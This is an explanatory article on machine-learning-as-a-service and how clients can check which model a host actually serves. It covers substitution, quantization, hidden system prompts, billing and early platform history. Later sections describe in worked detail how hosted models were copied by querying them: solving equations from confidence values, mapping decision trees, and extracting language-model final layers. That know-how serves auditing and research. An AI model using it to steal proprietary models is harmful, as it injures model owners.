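# Machine learning as a service, and how clients can know which model answers them

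## What a client relies on when someone else runs the model

In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), one organisation trains or runs a model on its own computers and others use it over a network, usually paying by the query or by the amount of text. The client sends an input (a photograph, a question, a page of code) and gets an answer back, while the model stays on the provider's computers. Cloud platforms such as Amazon SageMaker work this way, as do the services through which programmers reach large language models like Claude and GPT-6.

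A client that rents a model avoids the cost of the hardware but cannot inspect the model file, as it could if it ran the model on its own machines. It has black-box access, meaning that it sees only what it sent and what came back. The client must either trust that the answer came from the model it is paying for or find some way to check.

### The model as a function

A trained model is a mathematical function. He, Zhang and Lee (2018) write it in *VerIDeep* as $y = f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input turned into numbers, $y$ is the output, and $\theta$ is the weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. The model's architecture fixes which sums and multiplications to perform and in what order, and the weights are the numbers to multiply by. Changing some weights gives a different function, though it may agree with the old one on almost every input.

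For a classifier, $y$ is a short list of probabilities. Given a picture of a road sign, the classifier might return 0.97 for "stop", with the remaining 0.03 spread over the other labels. The 0.97 is its confidence value. The same picture gives the same list every time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The host's software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Because the choice is random, the same model can give two different answers to the same question, so a client can't detect a substituted model just by asking twice and comparing.

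### One query, out and back

An insurance company might answer its customers' questions with Qwen3.8-27B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. When a customer types a question into the company's app, the company's software puts it in a request with the model's name, some settings, and the system prompt (the company's standing instructions, which the model reads before the customer's words). The software then sends the request to an endpoint, the network address where somebody offers that model under that name.

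Suppose the endpoint belongs to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies' machines. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the service compares hosts on price, speed and reliability in recent traffic, then picks one at random, sending most requests to those that do best. Two identical requests sent a minute apart can therefore run on different companies' computers. The chosen host converts the text to tokens, runs the model, samples the answer, and returns it with a model name and a token count for the bill. OpenRouter passes the answer to the insurer, which passes it to the customer.

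Encryption protects requests and responses from outsiders on each connection, but not from a service that relays them between connections. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a study of services that pass requests between clients and providers, describes how such a router ends the client's encrypted session and opens a second one to the provider, so the router holds the whole exchange in readable form while it handles the request. From outside the router, the client can't tell whether it received the provider's exact response or a replacement.

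The example has five parties. The developer trained the model, and the host runs it. The intermediary (here OpenRouter) passes queries and answers along. The client, here the insurer, pays for the answers and relies on them. The end user is the customer, who may not know that any of the others exist.

One firm can play several of these roles. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) make the same point about the parties they list in *SoK*, a survey of how to govern machine learning, but they assign deployment to the model's builder or owner rather than to a separate host. The host should be listed separately because different companies can host the same model. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers two services that let a client use Anthropic's Claude models through an AWS account. Anthropic operates the machinery for Claude Platform on AWS, so it is both developer and host, while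 AWS operates the machinery for Amazon Bedrock. A client who switches between these services keeps the same model but has to trust a different company to run it.

The client may also be the developer. He and colleagues study a customer who trains a model, uploads it to a cloud platform and lets end users query it there. This customer still has the original and can use it as a reference model, a trusted copy to compare with the hosted one. The insurer could download Qwen's weights and do the same if it had the hardware. A client of a closed model like Claude has no copy, so it must compare the hosted model with something else, typically the developer's own endpoint.

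### What "the promised model" means

A client expects a classifier $f_\theta$, and the host serves some $f_{\theta'}$. The hosted model has integrity if the two functions agree on every input. The definition requires agreement on every input because an intruder can plant a backdoor that affects only a few, for example by altering a face-recognition model so that it errs only on people wearing one particular pair of glasses.

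Equality of single answers won't do for a language model, since honest answers vary. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compare distributions instead. Let $P_{spec}(y|x)$ be the probability that the promised model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{actual}(y|x)$ the probability that the endpoint gives it. The provider is honest if

$$P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x)$$

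for all the prompts $x$ that the client might send. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, add the settings $c$ that the client asked for, and require the two distributions to match for a given prompt and given settings. That is an improvement, because the same weights with different settings produce a different spread of answers.

Applied strictly, though, the equation would class many honest hosts as dishonest, because hosts choose default settings and seldom document them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore uses a looser definition, by which a host is honest if the promised model would have produced the answers under at least one of a set of legitimate configurations. The set has to be fairly broad. In earlier profiling work, the same group found that the model developer's own endpoint applied a penalty of about 1.5 to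 tokens that had already appeared in the text, so a strict comparison with a plain copy of the weights would wrongly suggest that the developer was serving a different model.

What belongs in the legitimate set depends on what the host promised, which statistics can't determine. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *What the Middleman Delivers*, a study of 20 intermediaries, that a difference from the official service is not in itself a breach, since the client may have accepted a disclosed fallback model or a disclosed wrapper around the prompt. Promises also differ in scope. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises never to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change and occasionally alter its behaviour. Some of its older models also have short aliases that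 point to the most recent dated version, so a client who uses an alias has no promise of one fixed model.

Integrity in this sense is narrower than everyday usage suggests, and some neighbouring properties need keeping apart from it:

- **Confidentiality** concerns who reads or keeps the data. Wu and colleagues point out that an intermediary can store whole conversations while returning correct answers.
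- **Availability** concerns whether an answer comes at all. A host that rejects requests because it is full has failed its clients without deceiving them. The two properties can pull against each other: Cai and colleagues mention that a host under heavy load might reroute requests to a less busy variant of the model, which keeps answers flowing and breaks the promise.
- **Accuracy** concerns whether the answer is right. If the promised model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a faithful host will deliver "Sydney".

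The gap between accuracy and integrity runs the other way too. He and colleagues cite a result in which compression shrank VGG-16, an image classifier, to a forty-ninth of its size at a cost of 0.33% in accuracy. A client who measured only accuracy would hardly notice, yet would be getting a different model. (Chandrasekaran and colleagues use "integrity" for the correctness of a system's outputs, so that a self-driving car that misreads the road lacks it even when it runs exactly the intended software. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it answers another question.)

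### What can differ behind an unchanged name

Most obviously, the client relies on the host to run the right weights. Cai and colleagues list three possible substitutes: a smaller model of the same family (8 billion weights instead of 70 billion), a model of another family, and a version of the right model further trained on other data. A host could serve any of these under the name the client asked for. The smaller model saves the host money, but the host may serve the others without any bad intent.

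The client also relies on the host's choice of numerical precision. Quantization rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Language models mostly run with 16 bits per weight, according to OpenRouter, and hosts offer versions with 8, 6 or 4. Four bits can represent only sixteen values. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the storage for a model of 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to 35, so the host needs far fewer expensive chips. The rounded model usually answers much like the original but does worse on certain prompts. OpenRouter lets clients filter hosts by precision, but one of the listed values is "unknown".

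Sampling settings, chiefly temperature, govern how the host draws tokens from the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2. With the same weights, the host draws "Sydney" one time in five at temperature 1, about 6 times in 100 at 0.5, and one time in three at 2. Under another setting, top-p, the host keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$ and discards the rest. In May 2025 Anthropic lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models (*Release Notes*, 2025). It announced the change and told clients how to undo it, but a client who didn't read the notes had a slightly different service from that day on. If a client requests certain options, such as a response format, that none of the model's hosts supports, the intermediary OpenRouter forwards the request anyway and those options have no effect.

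A host or intermediary can also add hidden instructions by putting its own system prompt before the client's. *API-TAIL* sorted 36 OpenRouter endpoints, each offering one of two open models, and set aside 10 because each served roughly 4-bit weights, documented its own system prompt, or ignored the client's requested temperature.

Routing determines which machine, and sometimes which model, handles a request. The host can disclose this to the client. For example, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option that lets a client name a second model to take over when the first one's safety classifiers decline a request. The response then names the model that answered. Without such disclosure, a host can send, say, one request in ten to a cheaper model and the rest to the one the client requested. The client can't detect this partial substitution from any single answer.

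Whoever handles the answer can edit it on the way back. Miao and colleagues list this among the things an intermediary can do, along with adding search results or tools that the client never asked for. Hosts also rewrite text, sometimes openly. Many language models now write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a client can choose to see a summary of that reasoning, written by a different model from the one it requested. A host can also weaken answers on chosen topics. Anthropic did so in June 2026 for requests about building frontier language models. Willison (2026) publicised the measure in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and after complaints Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible.

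Finally, the client also has to trust the host's bill. Billing falls outside the definition of integrity, since a host can serve exactly the promised model and still overcharge for it. *CoIn* (2025), a proposal for auditing such bills, describes a client who pays for $m$ reasoning tokens and $n$ answer tokens but sees only the answer tokens, with $m$ often much larger than $n$. A dishonest host could overstate $m$ or, as *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) adds, pad the reasoning with filler, which inflates the charge even though the count is accurate. The client can't confirm even an honest count. Anthropic warns its clients that the number of output tokens billed will not match the number they can see. Input counts are easier to check, because the client can send the same request to the official service and compare. Wu and colleagues found five intermediaries that reported between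 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official count, but they couldn't tell whether the extra tokens were real hidden instructions or appeared only on the bill.

### Why a hash from the host settles nothing

A client might seem able to check which model is answering by asking the host for the model's hash. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard procedure computes from a file, and for practical purposes any change to the file changes the string. If the developer publishes the hash of its model's weights, anyone who downloads them can recompute the hash and confirm that their copy matches the original.

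A client can't rely on a hash of the model file to show which model answered, because the host under suspicion is the one reporting the hash. For this reason, He and colleagues reject hashing. A host that has swapped the model can hash a stored copy of the original file, or copy the hash from the developer's website, and answer queries with something else. A hash is evidence about a file, and nothing in it connects that file to the computation that produced the client's answer. The model name returned with each answer has the same weakness, because the host or the intermediary writes it.

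(A hash does help a client who already trusts the host and worries about damage in transit or an intruder in the storage system, provided the intruder hasn't also reached the software that computes it.)

### False alarms and power

An integrity check is any procedure that gives the client evidence about which model is answering. Because answers vary even when the endpoint is honest, a check can raise a false alarm or miss a real difference. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs on an honest endpoint in which the check flags it. Power is the share of runs on an endpoint serving a different model in which the check detects the difference. Both measures are needed to judge a check, since one that never flags any endpoint has a false-alarm rate of zero but no power.

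Suppose a check has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 70%, and a client runs it once on each of 100 endpoints, 10 of which cheat. On average, it catches 7 of the cheating endpoints and wrongly flags 4.5 of the 90 honest ones, so about four in ten flags are false. If only one of the 100 endpoints cheats, the check produces on average about 5 false flags and 0.7 true ones, so a flagged endpoint is most likely honest. An honest endpoint that is checked every day for a month has a 79% chance of being flagged at least once, if the runs are independent.

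The false-alarm rate is hard to estimate in practice because it depends on how honest providers run their models. *AgentProv* (2026), a study of services that let a model operate software tools, reports that system prompts added by the provider cause text-based checks to flag honest providers for substitution. Miao and colleagues likewise found that for some models even a minor configuration change was enough to trigger a false alarm.

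The power to detect a substitution depends just as much on the kind of substitution. Across 26 endpoints, the check in *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged any given honest endpoint in at most 6.9% of runs. It was also tested in simulated audits of 200 requests, where a previous release of Qwen replaced the current one for one request in ten. The check caught the substitution 69% of the time when an outside host served the old release, but never when the developer's own platform served it. Doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help.

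## 2010 to 2015: the first machine learning services

The first machine learning services mostly sold training. A client uploaded a table of its own records, and the provider's computers looked for patterns in it. The provider then charged for the resulting model's predictions, usually without giving the client the model itself.

### Five platforms and their dates

Clients could choose from five platforms by the end of 2015, and Google's was the earliest. On 19 May 2010, *BigQuery and Prediction API* (Agarwal and Breckenridge, 2010) announced a free preview for a limited number of developers. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that lets one program use another. With this one, an app could send Google a customer's review and get back a judgement of whether it was favourable. Google had a price list by January 2011, and in May it opened the service to anyone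 who signed up (Green, 2011, *Google Prediction API helps all apps to adapt and learn*). Researchers at Ford were already using it to predict a driver's destination from past trips, hoping to save fuel in plug-in hybrids.

Later accounts often leave out this early start. *MLaaS* (Ribeiro, Grolinger and Capretz, 2015) dates Google's API to 2014. CIO's *Microsoft launches machine learning as an Azure service* calls Microsoft's product the first general machine learning service from a major cloud vendor, but Google's own posts show that its service had already been open to all for almost four years.

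Microsoft (2014) announced Azure Machine Learning on 16 June 2014, with a preview to follow in July. Microsoft's *General availability* (2015) dates the general release to 18 February 2015. CIO gives 1 April for the full service, and Microsoft's page of support dates, *Machine Learning Studio (classic)*, gives 18 May, but the February notice is the best guide to when clients could sign up because it is the company's own announcement from the time. Users built a model in a web browser by dragging and dropping components, as CRN's *Microsoft Launches Azure Machine Learning Service* describes, and could then publish it as a web service. One early client, eSmart Systems of Norway, used forecasts from the service to control electrical load in individual buildings automatically, so a bad prediction could have physical effects before anyone checked it.

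Amazon Machine Learning followed on 9 April 2015. *Amazon Web Services Announces Amazon Machine Learning* (2015) presented it as a service for developers with no machine learning experience, and as the technology behind more than 50 billion predictions a week inside Amazon.

The other two platforms came from outside the big cloud companies. Five founders started BigML in 2011, according to Machine Learning Mastery's *BigML Review*, and built the service around decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction by working through a chain of simple questions, such as whether a customer has ordered in the past 90 days or spent more than $200. BigML displayed the whole tree, so clients could trace the questions that led to any prediction. It also let clients download their models, which Google didn't allow. PredictionIO, launched in 2013, was open-source software that a firm could install and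 run without an outside host, but the firm then needed its own machines and someone to maintain them.

A few ready-made models were also on sale. Sirosh's *Announcing the General Availability of Azure Machine Learning* lists Microsoft services for recommending products, spotting anomalies and analysing text, which websites could use without training a model. Google planned a gallery where developers could sell access to models they had trained, such as one that judged the mood of social media posts. BigML also had a gallery, with paid access as an option.

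Someone who subscribed to a stranger's model through such a gallery was in a weaker position than someone who had trained one, because the subscriber had neither the training data nor a copy of the model and depended on both the seller and the host. Testing could also be slow. Google's *Pricing and Terms of Service* limited each user to 100 predictions a day across all its hosted demonstration models.

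### The need, and one open design

Ribeiro and colleagues explain why clients would accept this dependence. Large companies could pay for their own machine learning, but small firms, developers and researchers faced a steep learning curve and often couldn't afford the computing. A shared platform spreads the cost of the machines over many users and lets them work through a fixed set of requests without handling the details.

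The sellers made the same case with stories. Amazon said one developer took 20 minutes to solve a problem that had taken two others 45 days, and both models reached 92% accuracy. Microsoft said the research-sharing company Mendeley built a model within two weeks that was 30% more accurate than one its developers had spent months on. Both stories come from launch announcements that don't describe the earlier attempts in any detail, so they are poor evidence of how much a typical client would gain. They do show that clients were paying mainly to save skilled labour. Clients who lacked skilled staff were also poorly equipped to check the results.

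Ribeiro and colleagues published their own platform, including its source code, and their paper describes how such a service works. The first component prepares the data by merging records from different sources (such as electricity readings and weather reports for the same dates), removing missing or extreme values, and computing any extra columns the model needs.

The client then asks the platform to build a model, naming an algorithm and its settings. The platform loads the algorithm's code into a new instance and returns an identifier for it, but has not yet trained the model.

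For training, the client sends a table of past cases with the right answers included. The platform uses the table in two ways at once: it fits the model to the data, and it validates the algorithm by K-fold cross-validation. Validation splits the $n$ cases at random into $K$ equal parts, trains on all the parts but one, measures the errors on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has had its turn. One of the reported figures is the mean absolute error,

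$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|y_i - \hat{y}_i\right|,$$

where $y_i$ is the true answer for case $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction from a model that never saw that case. The platform stores the results in a report for the client.

The report describes the $K$ trial models. The platform trains the model that will answer the client's queries separately, on the full table. Its errors should be similar to theirs if the algorithm is stable and new cases resemble the old ones, but nobody has measured them directly. To measure them, the client can send a separate test request containing further cases with known answers, and the platform compares its predictions with those answers.

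To get predictions, the client sends new cases without answers. The platform immediately returns a receipt number, then computes the predictions and stores them until the client collects them, so the connection doesn't have to stay open during a long job.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the design on an office building in Brampton, Ontario. Each day's record had 13 entries: the peak electricity demand, six weather measurements and six facts about the date, such as whether it was a holiday. They trained three models side by side with $K = 10$. The models were nearest neighbours, which predicts demand from the most similar past days; a small neural network; and support vector regression, which fits a curve while ignoring errors below a chosen size. Support vector regression was the most accurate in both validation and testing. The nearest-neighbour model beat the neural network in validation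 but had a larger mean square error in testing, so a ranking based on honestly reported validation results can still be wrong. The slower models did not delay the nearest-neighbour model, which finished validating while the other two were still running.

The example covers a single building and demonstrates the software more than it studies accuracy. It is useful here because anyone could read the code. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the designs of the Google, Microsoft and Amazon services were not public, which bothered them because outsiders couldn't add algorithms. Clients who wanted to check a hosted model had a bigger problem, because they had no specification to check it against.

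### From a customer table to a bill

Suppose an online shop in the autumn of 2015 wants to post an expensive catalogue to the customers most likely to buy from it. The shop has a table with a row for each past customer, giving age, postcode, previous spending and so on. The last column is 1 if the customer bought something from the previous catalogue and 0 if not. Another 50,000 customers have never received a catalogue. The launch post for AWS's *Amazon Machine Learning* service works through the same task with a bank's marketing data.

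The shop uploads its table to Amazon's storage service and points the machine learning service to it. The service scans the file, infers which columns hold numbers and which hold categories, and proposes a layout that the shop can correct. The shop marks the last column as the target, the value to predict. By default, the service trains a classifier on 70% of the rows and evaluates it on the remaining 30%.

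The evaluation produces the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen buyer than to a randomly chosen non-buyer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and AWS considers 0.9 very good for most purposes. An AUC of 0.9999 probably indicates a problem with the training data, such as a column that reveals the answer.

The classifier gives each customer a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the shop chooses a cut-off $t$. Customers with $s(x) \geq t$ get the label 1, and the shop sends them a catalogue. In the bank example, only 5% of customers reached the cut-off. AWS reports that at this cut-off, 1.3% of all predictions were false positives, 22% were false negatives and 77% were correct.

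If the shop's model did as well as the bank's, 50 out of every 1,000 customers would get a catalogue, of whom 37 would buy and 13 wouldn't. Another 220 willing buyers would get nothing. The model's precision, the share of chosen customers who buy, would be 74%, but its recall, the share of all buyers whom it finds, would be only 14%. Its 77% accuracy would be only slightly better than the roughly 74% that a model would get by answering 0 for everybody. The high cut-off still makes sense for a shop that hates wasting catalogues, but the shop has to understand these figures to know what it has bought.

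For the 50,000 new customers, the shop orders a batch of predictions and downloads a file with a label and a score for each. To get answers while a customer is browsing, it can switch on a real-time endpoint and send one record at a time. In AWS's sample response, the score is 0.10312237 and the label is 0 because the score is below the cut-off. The label depends on the cut-off in force when the query arrives, so anyone able to change the cut-off could change the labels without changing the model's weights. A client who kept only the labels would have trouble telling whether the cut-off or the weights had changed.

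The response also includes the name of the training algorithm, SGD (stochastic gradient descent), which adjusts the weights in small steps. The client has to trust the host that this name is accurate, as with the model name in a language model's response.

AWS charged $0.42 per hour of computing for analysis, training and evaluation, and $0.10 per 1,000 batch predictions. If the shop used two hours, it would owe $0.84 for the model and $5.00 for the 50,000 predictions, plus storage. Real-time predictions cost the same, but the endpoint added $0.001 per hour for every 10 megabytes of memory. A 100-megabyte model would add $7.20 over a 30-day month, even if no customer visited the site. From August 2015 the console displayed a cost estimate before the client ordered, as AWS (2015) announced.

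Predictions made up nearly all of a heavier user's bill. In a sample bill from AWS, 20 hours of computing cost $8.40 and 890,000 batch predictions cost $89.00.

Google charged more for a job of this size. In January 2011, Finley (2011) reported a fee of $10 a month for 10,000 predictions and $0.50 for each additional 1,000, and Google's undated price list has the same figures. The shop's 50,000 predictions would cost $30, plus a fifth of a cent for each megabyte of training data. At the Microsoft prices given in CIO, they would cost $25 if each prediction counted as one transaction. The shop would also pay $9.99 a month for each user, $1 an hour for the development tools and $2 an hour for computing. BigML sold credits for occasional use and subscriptions, which started at $15 a month for students according to Cloud Academy.

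### What the providers promised

The firmest promise was about uptime. Google guaranteed paying clients 99.9% availability, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, though it reserved the right to slow down clients whose heavy use threatened the service. *Machine Learning Studio*, Microsoft's comparison of its price tiers, lists a service-level agreement for the standard tier and none for the free one. Clients can check an uptime guarantee by timing outages, but it doesn't protect them against a change to the model.

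Google promised very little about accuracy. The entry on prediction accuracy in its *Frequently Asked Questions* reads, in full, "The better your data, the better the predictions." A reader commenting on Green's 2011 announcement asked for the service's precision and recall and what data Google had used to test them. There could be no single answer, because each client trained a different model on different data. Google did give each client an estimate of the error for its own dataset, calculated by cross-validation.

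The provider calculated that estimate on its own computers, so a client had to either trust it or test the model on spare labelled rows. The shop could leave 1,000 past customers out of the upload, request predictions for them later, and count the mistakes. At Amazon's prices, the predictions would cost ten cents.

The shop could also use the same 1,000 rows to detect changes. An unchanged classifier gives the same row the same score every time, so the shop could save the first scores, resend the rows every month and compare. A clear difference would mean that something had changed. Matching scores would be weaker evidence that nothing had, because a change might affect only other kinds of customer. The comparison also couldn't show that the first scores came from the model the shop had paid to train, since the shop had no independent copy.

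The services promised little about changes to a client's model. AWS's developer guide, *Amazon Machine Learning* (2024), promises that a model will remain available for at least two years after its creation, but this promise doesn't cover the model's answers. The guide also warns that AWS may delete a model that nobody has used for over two years. To help with record-keeping, every model has a permanent identifier and a name that the client can edit, so a client can rename "experiment #3" as "final production model" without changing the identifier. Google's price list and FAQ contain no promise to leave a trained model unchanged.

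Some services let clients update their models. Google's 2011 release let clients stream in new examples, and the model adapted as they arrived. Microsoft's 2015 release let developers retrain a model through the API, and let their customers retrain it with their own data. Such updates are useful to a shop whose customers' tastes change. They also meant that another firm's model could change for legitimate reasons after a client subscribed to it, so a difference in its answers was not by itself evidence of a fault or fraud.

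### What happened when the services closed

Google shut down the Prediction API on 30 April 2018. In a notice on its software library for the service, Google directed users to Cloud Machine Learning Engine, a different product. Clients who couldn't download their models had to train new ones from whatever data they had kept.

Retraining doesn't recover the old model. A different algorithm, or even the same one with a different random split of the data, produces different weights and so a different function. The shop would have to choose its cut-off again, because a score of 0.4 might not mean the same thing in the new model. If it had saved the old model's predictions, it could at least find the customers whose predictions changed.

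Microsoft gave its clients much more warning. On 24 August 2021, in *Machine Learning Studio (classic) will retire on 31 August 2024* (2021), it announced the end of the original service, by then renamed Machine Learning Studio (classic). From 1 December 2021 clients could create nothing new, but they could keep using what they had for almost three more years. The replacement was the newer Azure Machine Learning, and moving to it took work. In a list of Azure services about to retire, the consultancy XTIVIA gives the plan for this one as "rebuild" and for several others as "migrate".

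Amazon no longer updates its service or accepts new users, but it keeps the documentation online for existing users. AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?* recommends SageMaker AI, which Amazon launched as SageMaker in November 2017. The last change recorded in the old service's developer guide is from August 2016, sixteen months after that service launched.

Google's clients had to move a second time. By July 2019 Cloud Machine Learning Engine had become part of a product called AI Platform, according to an archived copy of Google's *Cloud Machine Learning Engine*. In July 2023 Google declared the older version of AI Platform's prediction service obsolete and said it would shut it down on 31 January 2025, then delete all models and deployments still there. It advised clients to move to Vertex AI, another of its services.

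## 2016 and 2017: what clients could find out about a hosted model

A client that could not download its model could still learn about it by sending queries and studying the answers, and two groups of researchers measured how much. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried to copy hosted models. Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Complexity vs. Performance*, compared how well the platforms' models predicted. Neither group asked whether a host serves the model it promised, but their results bear on that question.

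### What five services disclosed

Tramèr and colleagues compared the five services as they stood in early 2016.

| Service | Client can download the model | Answers include confidence values | Training algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Logistic regression, according to its documentation |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Client chooses |
| BigML | Yes | Yes | Client chooses |
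| PredictionIO | Yes | No | Client chooses |

BigML's clients were best able to check their host because they could download a model and use it as a reference. Google's clients were least able to, since they received neither a copy of the model nor the name of the method that produced it. They did receive confidence values, which turned out to reveal a great deal about the model.

### Copying a model by solving equations

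Logistic regression is the easiest of these models to copy. It multiplies each of an input's $d$ features by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the intercept, and turns the total into a probability:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta)}}.$$

The unknowns are the $d$ weights and the intercept $\beta$, which makes $d+1$. Rearranging the formula gives

$$w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta = \ln\frac{f(x)}{1 - f(x)}.$$

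A client who chooses the input and receives the confidence value knows everything here except the weights and the intercept. Each query therefore gives the client one linear equation, and $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all the unknowns.

For a model with two features, the attacker might first send (0, 0) and get back 0.5. Since $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, the intercept is 0. The query (1, 0) returns 0.731, and $\ln(0.731/0.269)$ is 1, so the first weight is 1. The query (0, 1) returns 0.269, so the second weight is −1. The attacker can now predict the answer to any query without sending it. At (3, 1), for example, the total is 3 − 1 = 2, so the model will return 0.881. This works only if the three points do not lie on one line. If the attacker had sent (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), it would have learned nothing about the second weight.

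Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a range of two-class models and needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, not on the size of the training set.

The group then attacked the live services of Amazon and BigML, using models it had trained in its own accounts. On Amazon it copied a model that recognises handwritten digits with 650 queries, in 70 seconds and for seven cents. The model has ten classes, each with 64 weights and an intercept, so there are 650 unknowns. (With more than two classes the equations are no longer linear, but a computer can solve them by successive approximation.)

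An Amazon model that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries to copy, because Amazon transformed the data before feeding it to the model. By default, it sorted the values of each numeric feature into bins, such as age bands, and the model learned a separate weight for each bin. The attackers first had to find the bin edges. They did this by changing one number at a time and watching for a jump in the answer.

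BigML's models were decision trees, which an attacker can't copy by solving equations. Every input that reaches the same leaf (the end of one chain of questions) gets the same label and confidence value. Tramèr and colleagues used that pair to identify the leaf, then varied one feature at a time to see when the pair changed, which revealed the questions leading to that leaf. BigML also accepted queries with features left blank and answered them from the point in the tree where the missing feature was needed, so an attacker could map the tree from the top down. Copying a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries, and copying a 193-leaf tree that predicted how people like their steak took 4,013. Both copies matched the originals on all tested inputs.

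*Hype or Reality?* (atakancetinsoy, 2016), a post on BigML's blog, replied that the attack posed no threat to the company's clients, because they could already download their own models and none of them charged others for predictions. The post also called many of the results obvious, since anyone who can collect enough labelled answers can train an imitation. That is true of rough imitations, but the attack's copies of logistic regressions and decision trees were practically perfect. The post had better support for its claim that more complex models, such as large collections of trees, could only be approximated.

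A host could make copying harder by returning labels without confidence values. On two-class linear models, an attack that used only labels needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as an attack that solved equations built from the confidence values. Rounding the confidence values helped less. BigML already rounded them to five decimal places, and Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five made no difference to their attack on models with several classes.

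### The same equations as an integrity check

The attack could also serve as an integrity check, though this is an inference that Tramèr and colleagues did not test. A client that knows the weights of its logistic regression can send the same $d+1$ queries, solve for the weights from the answers, and check whether they match.

If an intruder changes the second weight in the example from −1 to −0.9, the query (0, 1) returns 0.289 instead of 0.269. The client solves the equations and finds that the second weight has changed. The label for that query is 0 either way, so a client that looked only at labels would not notice the change.

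The check is exact for logistic regression, because two such models that give the same confidence values at $d+1$ suitable points have the same weights and agree on every input. The online shop's method of resending old rows does not guarantee this.

The guarantee assumes that the endpoint uses the same logistic regression model for every request. A dishonest host might recognise test queries such as (0, 0) and (1, 0), which don't look like customer data, and use the right model only for them. The client can compute the correct answer to any query, so it can guard against this by checking a random sample of real ones. This provides good statistical evidence, but not proof. If the host alters 1% of the answers, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer.

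Rounding also limits what the client can detect. With five decimal places, an answer near 0.5 fixes the total in the equation to within 0.00002, but an answer near 0.9999 fixes it only to within 0.05, so a small change in a weight could go unnoticed. The client should therefore choose queries whose answers are close to 0.5.

A client also has to know the weights first, and of the four services that ran models on their own computers, only BigML let clients download their models. An Amazon client could extract the weights right after training and again later to detect any change in between. It would also have a working copy of its model, which Amazon didn't offer. As with the shop's saved scores, though, a match wouldn't show that the first version was the right one.

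### Why the check does not extend to large networks

A neural network also multiplies and adds, but in layers, with a non-linear step between them. A common choice for that step, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay at zero, the whole network follows one linear formula. When a unit switches on or off, the formula changes. Solving $d+1$ equations therefore reveals at most the formula for one region of inputs. Twenty units allow up to about a million on-off patterns, though many of these never occur.

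A client that has the network's weights can still run its own copy and compare answers. Any difference beyond rounding means that something has changed. But even if a thousand answers match, the client can no longer be sure that the rest do, so the hosted model could contain a backdoor. Later researchers looked for queries whose answers are especially sensitive to altered weights.

A client can't easily recover a model's weights by querying it. Tramèr and colleagues tried to copy a small network with 2,225 unknowns. The copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs after one query per unknown, and on 99.96% after five. The solving procedure can end with a wrong set of weights that fits the answers fairly well, which can't happen with logistic regression.

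Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, explain why a copy that gives the same answers as a network on every input could still have different weights. Swapping two units in a layer along with their connections changes no answers, nor does doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it. This ambiguity doesn't matter for integrity, which concerns the answers. The larger obstacle is approximating the network's function at all. When Biswas and colleagues rebuilt two networks that classify small photographs, their copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs, even with inside information about the originals.

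Exact copying has become possible for some networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the progress from logistic regression to ReLU networks with many layers, and recovers such networks without knowing the number or size of the layers beforehand. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that earlier methods got stuck in the first layers of deeper networks.

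These attacks depend on changing an input by a tiny amount, which is impossible with a word. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason why the attacks did not scale to commercial language models, along with the models' size, their different components and the limited precision of their outputs.

Clients can still use linear algebra to learn about a language model's last layer. That layer multiplies a list of perhaps 4,096 internal numbers by a fixed table of weights to produce a score for each of about 100,000 tokens. Once a client has collected 4,096 independent sets of scores, every later set must be a weighted sum of those, as long as the table stays the same. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the last layers of two small OpenAI models, up to a transformation that can't be determined from the outputs.

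Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, show how clients can use the same fact to check whether a model has changed. If new scores don't fit the old pattern, the last layer has changed. In their tests on an open model, the pattern distinguished even neighbouring saved versions from the same training run. A good fit confirms only that the last layer is the same. If the scores fit but the answer to a fixed prompt has changed, the host may have altered its hidden instructions or some earlier part of the network.

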